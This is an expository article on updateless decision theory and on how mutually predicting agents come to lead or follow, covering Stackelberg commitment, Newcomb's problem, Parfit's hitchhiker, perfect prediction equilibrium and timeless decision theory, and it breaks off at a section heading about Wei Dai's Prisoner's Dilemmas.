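# Sequential moves and leader selection in updateless decision theory

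## Leaders, followers and logical dependence

In a sequential game, one player moves and another sees the move and responds. Moving first is often an advantage, because the second player has to adapt to a choice already made. The order in time normally determines who counts as moving first, but not when players can predict or simulate one another or, if they are computer programs, read one another's code. A player who will act next week can then influence what another does today, because the other has already predicted that action.

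Updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice, grew out of problems of this kind. Wei Dai (2009) proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on the online forum LessWrong. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy specifies what to do for every possible observation. An updateful agent instead revises its beliefs based on what it observes and then picks the action that looks best. When two updateless agents can predict each other, each may want to be the leader, the player whose policy the other responds to and who does not adjust in return. The order in which they act does not determine which of them leads.

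### Leading by commitment

The idea of a leader in ordinary game theory comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose model of two competing firms lets one fix its output before the other. In the general version, as described in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), a leader commits to a strategy and one or more followers observe it. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006) uses a small game to show how much a player can gain by being the leader. The row player picks Up or Down, the column player picks Left or Right, and each cell gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

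| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose simultaneously, Up gives the row player one point more than Down whatever the column player does. The column player can see this, so he expects Up and picks Left, and the row player gets 2. Up and Left form the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If the row player can instead commit to Down before the column player chooses, Right becomes his best response (the option that gives him the most, given what she does), and she gets 3. She gains a point by committing to an action that is worse for her than Up against either column.

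She can do better still by committing to a mixture, such as tossing a fair coin between Up and Down. He then expects half a point from either column, and she averages 3.5 if he picks Right. To avoid relying on how he breaks the tie, she can play Down with 51 per cent probability, which makes Right strictly better for him and lowers her average only to 3.49. Game theorists call the result of the leader's best commitment, given an optimal reply, the Stackelberg outcome. Her gains do not benefit the column player, who gets 1 in simultaneous play, 1 when she commits to Down, and half a point when she commits to the coin.

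Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through the same game with every row payoff one point lower, and explains that the commitment must be absolute and that the follower must see it before he moves. Merely announcing Down fails because he knows she would gain a point by going back on her word. If she tosses the coin first and then commits to whichever action comes up, he answers Up with Left and Down with Right, and she never gets more than 3. She gets the 3.5 only against a follower who responds to her policy without knowing how the coin will land, which is an odd position for a human rival but a natural one for a predictor who has her source code.

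Leading can also hurt a player. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whoever commits to heads loses. The leader can avoid this harm by committing to a mixture, which is a random choice with set probabilities. Conitzer explains that in zero-sum games the best mixed commitment is the strategy that secures the most against the worst possible reply. In matching pennies this is a fair toss, and the leader breaks even, as in simultaneous play. More generally, according to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), a leader's highest payoff is at least as high as the player's payoff in their best correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. A player therefore has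 good reason to want to lead, provided that mixtures are available and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor.

### Order without a clock

Theorists usually draw a sequential game as a tree. They fix the order of play first, from the root to the leaves, and then mark on the branches what each player knows. In *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) start with information instead, adapting to games a model that Witsenhausen built for control theory. They specify what each agent's decision may depend on, and the order of play, if there is one, follows from those specifications.

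In Heymann and colleagues' version of the Stackelberg game, the leader's decision may depend at most on the state of nature, while the follower's may also depend on the leader's decision. They remark that this description has "no explicit time arrow", even though it uses the words leader and follower. Given the information each agent has, only the leader can be called "first". Two players who choose simultaneously need no order, whereas in a game tree the theorist must arbitrarily place one above the other.

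The description does not specify how the follower learns the leader's decision. The follower could observe it or accurately predict it beforehand. If the follower predicts it, the leader could act second.

### What an updateless agent chooses

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that receives an input representing all its memories and observations and must return an output. Any program that calls S on that input will receive the output S chooses. The choice also changes how a program runs if it never calls S but contains a different routine that always gives the same answers. Dai calls effects of the second kind logical consequences of the choice. Logical dependence is the broader term for one agent's choice varying with another's, with no physical signal between them, because their computations have something in common or compute something about each other.

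His first example is counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to end with $5,050 on average ($0 on heads and $10,100 on tails), while an agent that would refuse ends with $100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays, while an updateful agent that has seen heads compares ending with $0 to ending with $100 and keeps its money.

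An agent using this first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0, chooses the response to its actual observation that looks best from its prior, its beliefs before any observation. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a simple case. Somebody flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20, but also simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to choosing $10 on the other side, and assumes its choice on this side doesn't affect q. Choosing $10 is then worth 10q and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so it takes the smaller sum whenever q is above two thirds. If it reasons the same way on both sides of the coin, it chooses $10 on both, which bears out its pessimistic belief.

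UDT 1.1, Dai's repair, chooses the whole policy at once. Of the four policies here, one for each pair of answers, two mismatch and pay nothing, one pays $10 and one pays $20, so the agent gets $20 whichever way the coin lands. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the general rule as a calculation that uses no input. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes EU(f), the sum over possible histories E of M(f, E) × U(E), where M(f, E) is the probability of the history if the agent implements f and U(E) is the history's utility. It then finds the mapping f\* with the highest EU. When an input X arrives, the agent looks up f\*(X) and acts on it. From here on, UDT means this version.

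*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) shows that a one-player game tree captures most of this with standard tools. Each node belongs either to chance or to the player, and the player's nodes form information sets. The player knows which set it is in but not which node, so a strategy must give the same instructions throughout a set. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree. In counterfactual mugging, the player has one node on the heads branch and another on the tails branch, where the predictor runs its simulation. Both nodes are in the same information set, so a single instruction governs the real and simulated payments, and paying has the higher expected utility. The model also gives the right answer for the coin with two prizes without modification, because a strategy already covers every information set.

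As cousin_it concedes, the model cannot represent a problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's prediction. The tree fixes in advance what the agent knows, but here the agent would learn the prediction through its own calculations.

There is a more serious gap concerning leadership. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, argues that a predictor's node in such a tree is equivalent to another of the player's own nodes, and adds that the theory has little to offer when several players choose freely and have their own goals. The theory treats the other players as robots to be understood from their source code. This is harmless when the other player is a mechanical predictor, but with a second updateless agent it assumes an answer to the question of who leads, because an agent that treats everyone else as machinery responding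 to its policy is already assuming that it is the leader.

### Dependence functions

Stating who leads requires a notation for what responds to what, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) provides one. The agent chooses a policy π, which in this setting is a probability for each available action. Each part of the environment that varies with this choice has a dependence function F, which maps π to that part's policy. The agent looks for the π that gives the highest expected utility after every part has responded.

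In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. Although the predictor acts first, its action is a function of the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Taking one box is then worth $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth $251,000.

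Agent A leads agent B when B's policy is a function F(π) of A's policy π, F(π) varies with π, and A's policy is not in turn a function of B's. A's choice is then logically earlier than B's, whichever of them acts first in time. Writers on the subject sometimes use the term "logical time" for this informal ordering of choices and computations by dependence. A does best to choose the π that gives it the highest utility when B plays F(π). If F(π) is B's best response to π, the result is the Stackelberg outcome. The definition also covers followers that do not best-respond, such as Newcomb's predictor, which is not maximising anything.

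Real dependence could be much more complicated than a linear relationship. In another of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying. Theodora decides twice, under a drug that erases her memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 points if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora's probability therefore rises with Dorothea's, but only from 1/6 to 5/6. Dorothea expects about 2.08 points whether she cooperates for certain or defects for certain. Her best policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which gives her about 2.19. As in the two-by-two game,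 she gains by mixing because the other player responds to her policy.

The function in this example describes Dorothea's beliefs, which Theodora may not share. If each twin thinks the other is the one who responds, both will calculate as leaders, and their calculations may be inconsistent. When leading is advantageous, this starts a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

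### Loops and copies

Dependence can also run both ways. If B's policy is a function F of A's, and A's policy is a function G of B's, neither agent leads, and the two policies must satisfy both equations together. Heymann and colleagues explain that in the intrinsic form, such closed-loop equations may have no solution, one solution or many, so Witsenhausen needed a separate condition to rule out cases with no solution or more than one.

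All of these cases occur in very small games. If two players each respond perfectly to the other's actual action in matching pennies, one copies and the other does the opposite, so no pair of actions satisfies both. If both want to match, heads with heads and tails with tails both work, and the equations don't determine which occurs. In the Conitzer–Sandholm game, the row player's best response to either column is Up and the column player's best response to Up is Left, so there is exactly one solution and the row player's payoff is back to 2. Whenever F and G are best-response functions, the solutions are the equilibria of the simultaneous game. The row player loses her extra point because the asymmetry between leader and follower is gone, even though each player may know the other's choice perfectly.

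Mutual dependence is therefore not a paradox in itself. Witsenhausen constructed a model with no consistent causal order that still has exactly one outcome for every combination of strategies. But because the dependence runs both ways, mutual prediction alone does not determine who leads.

When A and B are exact copies, they run the same computation on the same input, so there is only one policy to choose. In the notation of Cooper and colleagues, F is the identity function, which returns its input. Take an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with the twins' payoffs and one decision each. If her opponent's policy is independent of hers, Dorothea gains exactly 2 points by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Against an exact copy, who cooperates with the same probability p as she does, her expected payoff is 2 + p, which reaches its maximum of 3 when both always cooperate. Mutual cooperation is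 not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's policy stayed fixed, but exact copies can only change policy together.

The copies make a single choice that appears in two places, much as one instruction governs every node of an information set, so neither copy is responding to the other or leading it. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on cousin_it's post, pointed to a case where making a single choice is a handicap. Two copies in identical situations must choose A or B and win only if they choose differently. Deterministic copies always lose, while copies that can each toss their own coin win half the time. Copies with the same policy can therefore take different actions if they have independent randomness, and the theorist has to specify in the model whether they do.

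### Intervening or conditioning

So far we have taken F as given. People who accept the verdicts above still disagree about what it means to say that B's policy would be different if A's were different.

One camp treats the agent as intervening on a logical fact. In Cooper and colleagues' sketch of this idea, the agent chooses what its decision procedure outputs, which is a mathematical fact that affects both its own act and any prediction of it. This approach is attractive because an intervention changes only what lies downstream. In the standard smoking lesion problem, a brain lesion both causes cancer and inclines people to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion but doesn't cause it, and most people think it would be silly to abstain for that reason. An agent that intervenes on its own decision doesn't change whether it has the lesion, so it correctly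 smokes, while still taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

If a program in fact cooperates, then "this program defects" is mathematically false, and there is no settled rule for which other mathematical facts to keep when supposing it is true. In the discussion under his post, cousin_it raised the example of a coin replaced by a digit of π. One of the two "possible worlds" is then inconsistent, and nobody can say whether a second method of calculating the digit would give the same answer there or blow up the calculator.

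The other camp uses plain conditional probability, such as the probability that B cooperates given that my policy is to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues define expected utility this way, and the researcher Nate Soares, quoted on LessWrong, recalled that Dai was also holding out for an account based on conditioning. Conditioning works much better for agents that are similar but not identical. Suppose two programs approximate the same theory in slightly different code. They are technically different mathematical objects, so an agent that intervenes on its own output may conclude that the other's output won't change, and defect. An agent that conditions considers how often the two outputs match. If they match with probability r whichever action it takes, then with the twins' payoffs cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 5 − 3r, so it cooperates when r is above five sixths. The smoking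 lesion is an objection to conditioning, and defenders have to argue that the correlation disappears once the agent knows its own inclinations, or that the case is badly posed.

*Anthropic Decision Theory* offers another reading based on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. One can also try to do without logical dependence. An agent in Newcomb's problem might suspect that it is itself the predictor's simulation, in which case its choice determines by ordinary causation whether the box is full. Cooper and colleagues show that this reasoning can support the best policy for a wide class of dependence functions, but their methods need F to be continuous. A Stackelberg follower's best response is discontinuous. In the two-by-two game, it jumps from Left to Right as the probability of Down passes one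 half.

The choice of reading matters for leadership. Conditional probability has no direction. If my choice is evidence about yours, then yours is evidence about mine, so something else has to determine which of us responds to the other. Interventions do have a direction, but using them requires knowing which way the dependence runs between two pieces of mathematics. In 2009 Dai called reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem and used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder for a solution. LessWrong still lists the area as one that nobody has properly formalised. Cooper and colleagues include the dependence function in the problem statement, so they don't have to explain where it comes from. There seems to be no agreed formal account of how to derive the function that links two agents from their programs.

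## Parfit's hitchhiker: the player who acts last can lead

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the dependence between the two players comes from an everyday skill, because one of them is good at reading people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver there is a stranger, and he offers her a large reward to drive him home. He can't pay until they arrive, so for now he can only promise. He is also transparent, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. And he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. The stranger can tell, so he spends the night in the desert.

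Later versions of the problem have higher stakes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, quoted in LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is dying of thirst, and the driver, who is perfectly selfish and an expert on facial expressions, wants $100. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets the price at $1,000, gives the driver 99 per cent accuracy in detecting lies, and treats dying as equivalent to the traveller losing $1,000,000.

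Game theorists normally solve a sequential game by backward induction. They work out the last decision first, then use the answer to work out the decision before it. Once in town, the traveller does better by keeping his money. The driver foresees this and has nothing to gain from the trip, so she drives on. Both would have preferred a rescue followed by payment.

Resolving in the desert to pay doesn't help the traveller. Parfit considered this solution and rejected it, because a person who knows that he won't do something can't decide to do it. The driver responds to what the traveller will do in town, and the traveller's promise matters only as evidence of that.

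Suppose the traveller chooses a policy for what to do in town, and the driver's choice depends on this policy. Assume the price is $1,000 and the driver misreads honest and dishonest travellers equally often, 1 per cent of the time. A traveller who would pay loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,000,000 with probability 0.01, an average loss of $10,990. A traveller who would refuse dies with probability 0.99, an average loss of $990,000. At these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent.

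The traveller is therefore the leader, although the driver acts first, because her decision varies with his policy and not the other way round. Before he pays, he sees that she has rescued him, but his policy already specifies what to do when he sees that.

An agent can lose this advantage by updating too early, even if it accounts for correlations. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that paying brings no further good news to an evidential agent who has already reached the city. The agent would therefore refuse to pay, and the driver, predicting this, leaves it to die. UDT avoids this by evaluating the policy from the agent's position in the desert.

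### The price of a rescue

The usual versions of the story fix the price in advance and so leave out the bargaining. Suppose instead that the price is open, the trip costs the driver 5, and rescue is worth 100 to the traveller. If he pays p, she gains p − 5 and he gains 100 − p compared with no rescue. These gains total 95 at any price. Every whole-number price from 6 to 99 makes both better off.

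If the traveller leads, he commits to paying 6 in town and no more. The driver's best response is to rescue him, since she gains 1 by doing so and nothing by driving on. He keeps 94 of the surplus. If the driver leads, she commits to rescuing only people who will pay 99. The traveller's best response is to be someone who will pay 99, since that leaves him 1 better off than staying in the desert, and she gains 94. Each result is the Stackelberg outcome for the player who leads.

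The prices in between are also consistent with rational play. The traveller's policy is the amount he will pay, and the driver's policy is the least she will accept. If both numbers are 40, neither player gains by changing only their own. He would lose his rescue by offering less and waste money by offering more. She would lose the fare by holding out for more and gain nothing by accepting less. The same is true of every whole number from 6 to 99, so the game has 94 equilibria of this kind, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one is played. If both players calculate as leaders, he will pay at most 6, she will accept no less than 99, and he dies even though a rescue would have been worth 95 to the two of them together.

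An enforceable contract would solve only half of the traveller's problem. Suppose a court would hold him to his promise, and the driver names a price that he can take or leave. Backward induction now gives a rescue at 99, because he prefers losing 99 to losing 100. The contract makes his promise to pay credible but gives him no power over the price. Transparency can give him both, because if he really would refuse to pay more than 6, the driver can see that too. Whether he should adopt this policy depends on whether she adjusts her price to it. Against a driver who won't adjust, he could also consider refusing high prices only with some probability.

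### Competing with the past

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) gives a formal solution for games of this kind. In backward induction, a player treats earlier moves as fixed when she makes her own. The paper likens this to Cournot's model of competition, in which each firm takes the other's output as given. The players in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* instead engage in "a Stackelberg competition with the past". Each assumes that if she chose differently, the earlier players would have foreseen it and acted differently too. This assumption is about what would have been true if she had chosen otherwise, and doesn't imply that she can change the past.

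They also assume that the outcome of the game and the reasoning behind it are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. So a solution must be an outcome that the players still bring about when they all foresee it. To find it, one starts at the root of the game tree with every outcome as a candidate and applies two principles.

One principle is preemption. If everyone foresees an outcome, but the player at the current node has another branch where every remaining outcome is better for him, he will take that branch. The foreseen outcome then won't happen, so one discards it. Fourny and colleagues compare this self-defeating prediction to the time traveller who causes his grandfather's death and so prevents his own birth.

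The other principle is ordinary rational choice. If the current player prefers every remaining outcome in one branch to every remaining outcome in the others, he takes that branch. One then discards the other branches, moves to the next node and looks for outcomes to preempt there. The process ends when a single outcome remains.

Their simplest example is a trust game, which they call the assurance game. Peter moves first and can stay out or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate or betray him.

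| | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts, Mary betrays | −1 | 2 |

By backward induction, Mary would betray Peter, so he stays out and both get 0. In the perfect prediction equilibrium, everyone foresees the outcome. Betrayal can't be that outcome, because Peter would foresee it and stay out to get 0 instead of −1. That leaves him choosing between 0 from staying out and 1 from trusting, so he trusts, Mary cooperates, and both get 1. From Mary's point of view, if she were going to betray Peter, he would have anticipated it and she would have no move to make.

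Peter's option of staying out eliminates the betrayal even though he never stays out. Fourny and colleagues explain that the argument is a proof by contradiction. If everyone foresaw the betrayal, Peter would stay out and the betrayal would not happen, so the supposition that everyone foresees it must be false.

The same procedure works on longer games. In the take-or-leave game, a referee adds dollars to a pot and two players take turns to either take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it to grow. Fourny and colleagues adjust the payoffs slightly to avoid ties. In a version with five possible endings, Peter gets 1, 0, 3, 2 or 5, from the earliest ending to the latest. By backward induction, he takes the pot immediately and gets 1. In the perfect prediction equilibrium, Mary can't take the pot on her first turn, because Peter would get 0 and would have preferred to take his 1. She can't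 take it on her second turn either, because Peter would get 2 and would have preferred to take 3. The pot therefore grows until the end, and Peter gets 5.

### What the theorems guarantee

Fourny and colleagues prove that a game has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium if its tree is finite and has no chance moves, each player knows all the earlier moves, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The players must also reason in the way described above, and this must be common knowledge. The proof is short. At each node, nothing can eliminate the current player's best remaining outcome, so at least one outcome survives. If outcomes survived in two branches, the worst of them would be worse for the player than everything left in the other branch, and preemption would have removed it. So exactly one branch survives at each node.

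They also prove that the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for both players. If there were such an outcome, it must have dropped out at some node because the player there could guarantee himself something better. But the equilibrium outcome survived the same test, so it must give this player more than the discarded outcome does, which contradicts the assumption that the discarded outcome is better for both players.

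These are stronger guarantees than backward induction offers, but they don't determine who gets the surplus in the hitchhiker's bargain. Suppose the driver first decides whether to rescue the traveller, and he then decides how much to pay (leaving out a payment of exactly 5, which would make her indifferent). Preemption removes every payment below 5. The driver gains from any remaining payment, so she rescues him, and he pays the smallest, which is 6. If instead the driver names a price before setting off and the traveller can only pay it or refuse, preemption removes all the refusals, because she would rather have driven on. She then names the highest price available, so he pays 99 if the list stops there. (Refusals at different prices are tied, but small changes to the payoffs fix that.) Each tree has a unique equilibrium, but the theorist's choice of tree determines which player leads.

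If the list goes up to 150, the traveller pays 150, although he would have lost only 100 by staying in the desert. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge this kind of result. In an appendix, they go through all 18 games with the same shape as the trust game, which differ in how the players rank the three outcomes. Their equilibrium coincides with backward induction in 15 of them. In the trust game itself, it is better for both players than backward induction, and in the other two games it is worse for the second player.

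A traveller who was leading would never pay 150. He would compare the policies of paying and refusing, see that the driver would leave him behind if he refused, and choose to lose 100 instead. He doesn't make this comparison in the perfect prediction equilibrium. Once preemption has removed the unpaid rescue, paying is the only act consistent with his being in town. The equilibrium is a path through the tree, with no instructions for nodes the players never reach. "Stackelberg competition with the past" therefore describes the trust game well but can mislead elsewhere, because the earlier player's power to preempt may outweigh the later player's power to influence her.

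The condition of no chance moves also matters, since it excludes a driver who is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Fourny and colleagues argue that prediction needn't actually be perfect as long as the players believe it is. That explains how such players could reach the equilibrium, but a traveller who knew the driver's error rate would need the expected-value calculation above.

### When nobody moves first

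*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extended the idea to simultaneous games, where each player predicts the other's choice without seeing it. Fourny calls the solution the perfectly transparent equilibrium. It again rules out ties, and it allows only pure strategies, so players can't randomise. Each player is rational and predicts the other correctly, and this would still be true if either of them chose differently.

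The procedure starts with the payoff each player can guarantee regardless of what the other does. One discards every outcome that gives a player less than their guarantee, recalculates the guarantees from the remaining outcomes, and repeats. In Fourny's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which removes both outcomes where someone gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 2, which removes mutual defection, leaving only mutual cooperation.

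Symmetry isn't essential. Another of Fourny's games has three choices for each player and is different for the two of them:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 with Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 with Right. Only three outcomes meet both guarantees: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6), with the row player's payoff first. In the next round, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only (6, 8) remains. Both players prefer it to the game's Nash equilibrium, (5, 6).

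Fourny proves that when a perfectly transparent equilibrium exists, it is unique and Pareto-optimal. But some games don't have one, including a simplified version of the hitchhiker's bargain. Suppose the driver and the traveller each choose a price of 6 or 99 at the same time, and she rescues him only if the prices match. A mismatch is bad for both, so suppose the first round removes the mismatches. The driver can now guarantee herself a gain of 94 by choosing 99, which eliminates the match at 6. The traveller can guarantee himself 94 by choosing 6, which eliminates the match at 99. Nothing is left, however one breaks the ties between the two mismatches. Perfect prediction gives no answer here because there is no tree to determine who has the advantage, as there was in the sequential game. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the equilibrium to sequential games in which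 players may not know what others have already done.

### Two ways to be resolute

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar view of rational choice by studying people whose preferences shift as a plan unfolds. Such a person can be sophisticated and plan around what he predicts he will want later, as in backward induction. Or he can be resolute and carry out the plan that looked best at the outset, even if he would by then prefer to act differently. McClennen thought resolve is feasible when both the earlier and the later self do better than they would without it. The traveller who pays in town meets this condition, since he is better off than if he had never left the desert.

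Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* applies this to two players. Player A moves first and third, player B moves second, and each can end the game or continue. The outcome is d if A ends the game on the first move, c if B ends it on the second, b if A ends it on the third, and a if nobody ends it. Two resolute players aim for an outcome that both prefer to the result of backward induction.

In one of Lotito's cases, A ranks the outcomes a, b, d, c from best to worst, and B ranks them b, c, a, d. On the last move, A would choose a over b. B prefers c to a, so B would end the game at c on the second move. A prefers d to c, so A ends it at d on the first. But both players prefer either a or b to d. A wants to reach a and B wants to reach b, and the advice to be resolute doesn't determine which plan they should be resolute about.

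This is rare in Lotito's game. Of the 36 combinations of preferences she looks at most closely, 20 have no outcome that is better for both players than the backward induction outcome, 14 have one, and 2 have two. The hitchhiker's bargain has many more, because every price from 6 to 99 is better for both than no rescue. Perfect prediction equilibrium gives a unique answer in Lotito's case. A would end the game rather than accept c, which rules out c, so B has to continue and A takes a. But A gets her favourite outcome because of her position in the tree, and B could reasonably question whether that entitles her to it.

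Lotito suggests choosing the outcome the players would reach in a bargaining game with binding agreements, such as John Nash's bargaining solution. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without agreement, which Lotito takes to be their payoffs under backward induction. In the hitchhiker's bargain the product is (p − 5)(100 − p), which is highest at p = 52.5, so the price in whole units is 52 or 53 and the players share the surplus almost equally. This would be a sensible compromise if both players had accepted the rule. But if the driver adjusts to whatever the traveller will pay, the traveller does better with a policy of paying 6 and has no selfish reason to give it up.

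### Paying after the rescue

The traveller's gain from leading depends on his actually paying. The obvious objection is that once he is safe in town he has no reason to pay, because the driver can't undo the rescue and the $1,000 buys him nothing.

Parfit granted much of this for the sake of argument. He was discussing the self-interest theory, which holds that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. On this theory, it is rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy if he can, because trustworthy people get home, but it is irrational for him to pay when the time comes. Parfit didn't think this made the theory fail in its own terms, since a person who follows it will try to acquire the better disposition. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, makes a similar distinction about Newcomb's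 problem. Someone who takes both boxes can wish she were the type of person for whom the predictor leaves a million dollars. She envies that person's options but can still think that person's choice is a mistake.

On the updateless view, the traveller shouldn't re-evaluate the decision in town. The best policy includes paying on arrival, and the calculation that shows this gives the same result after he arrives. He can accept that refusing would now leave him $1,000 richer, but he denies that this should determine what he does.

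*Functional Decision Theory* gives three arguments for this kind of choice, using a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes that it treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker. First, agents who would take both boxes would bind themselves beforehand not to if they could, and it is cheaper simply to act that way without the binding. Second, these agents can expect information to harm them, so much so that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the boxes. Third, agents who leave the smaller sum behind end up richer, and the paper treats this argument as the one that gives the other two their force.

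A defender of the objection can accept that payers do far better on average among all travellers and still question whether that is the right group to compare. Among travellers who have reached town, refusers are $1,000 richer. If the driver never makes mistakes, no refuser reaches town, and the objection describes a situation that doesn't arise. But a driver who is wrong 1 per cent of the time does bring a few refusers to town, and an updateless traveller who gets there has to pay $1,000 even though paying gains him nothing further.

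Arbital also considers the objection that a traveller who pays must be deluded, since if he refused he would still be standing in the city and wouldn't vanish back into the desert. One answer is that nobody can observe the world in which he refuses. We can only imagine it, and a rule that changes the driver's prediction along with the traveller's decision is as legitimate as one that changes only his act. This answer matters most for timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT whose followers can update on being in the city and still reason that they would have died if their algorithm's answer had been to refuse. An updateless traveller instead compares policies from the desert, where the driver hasn't yet decided and travellers who would pay are much more likely to survive. He doesn't have to believe anything strange about what would happen if he refused in the city, but he does have to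 explain why he should still act on that comparison once he is there.

The best explanation available is consistency. Arbital describes an agent who is about to face Newcomb's problem and pays $100 for an assistant to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the second box. Later, the agent pays another $100 to send the assistant away if it can. A traveller who decides again in town would likewise pay in the desert to restrain himself and then pay in town to remove the restraint. A UDT agent has no such conflict. This argument won't persuade everyone, because some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept the conflict and consider it rational, according to *Functional Decision Theory*.

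Even on the updateless view, paying makes sense only if the driver is responding to what the traveller will do. If she can detect only his present sincerity, and he can mean his promise in the desert and abandon it in town, her decision doesn't depend on his policy for town. He then isn't leading her, and his best policy is to refuse to pay. Arbital's answer to a similar suggestion is that people don't have that much control over their faces and beliefs.

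## Two Prisoner's Dilemmas posed by Wei Dai

When the price of the rescue is fixed, the driver in Parfit's story only has to work out whether the traveller will pay. It is harder to say who leads when each player is predicting the other. Dai described two such games on LessWrong in August 2009. In one, a player does worse because it can calculate more, and in the other, a crude program does better than the sophisticated agents it meets.

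Both are Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the same payoffs will serve for both. Each cell gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays one point more than cooperating.

### Timeless decision theory

Dai raised the games while discussing timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created TDT, summarised it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Under TDT, an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, including the output of every other instance or simulation of that computation.

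Yudkowsky explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. If you know the exact initial state of each, a standard causal graph treats your remaining uncertainty about the two displays as independent, because you have already accounted for all their common causes. But if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus one does too. He therefore adds a node to the graph for the unknown result of the calculation, with an arrow from it to each display.

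A TDT agent represents its own decision by a node of this kind. To evaluate an action, it sets the node to that action and works out what follows, including what its copies do and what its predictors expect. This is the intervention on a logical fact described earlier. TDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. According to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, it also recommends mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A causal decision theory (CDT) agent considers only what its act physically causes, so it takes both boxes and defects. Unlike a UDT agent, a TDT agent chooses only an action, given what it now knows.

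Yudkowsky claimed that TDT is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep the theory, provided its payoff depends on its decisions and not on the algorithm that produces them. He admitted that he couldn't yet say how to draw the graph when computations reason about each other without simulating each other exactly. Both of Dai's games involve agents that reason about each other, so they test this unfinished part of the theory.

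### When one player can compute the other's move

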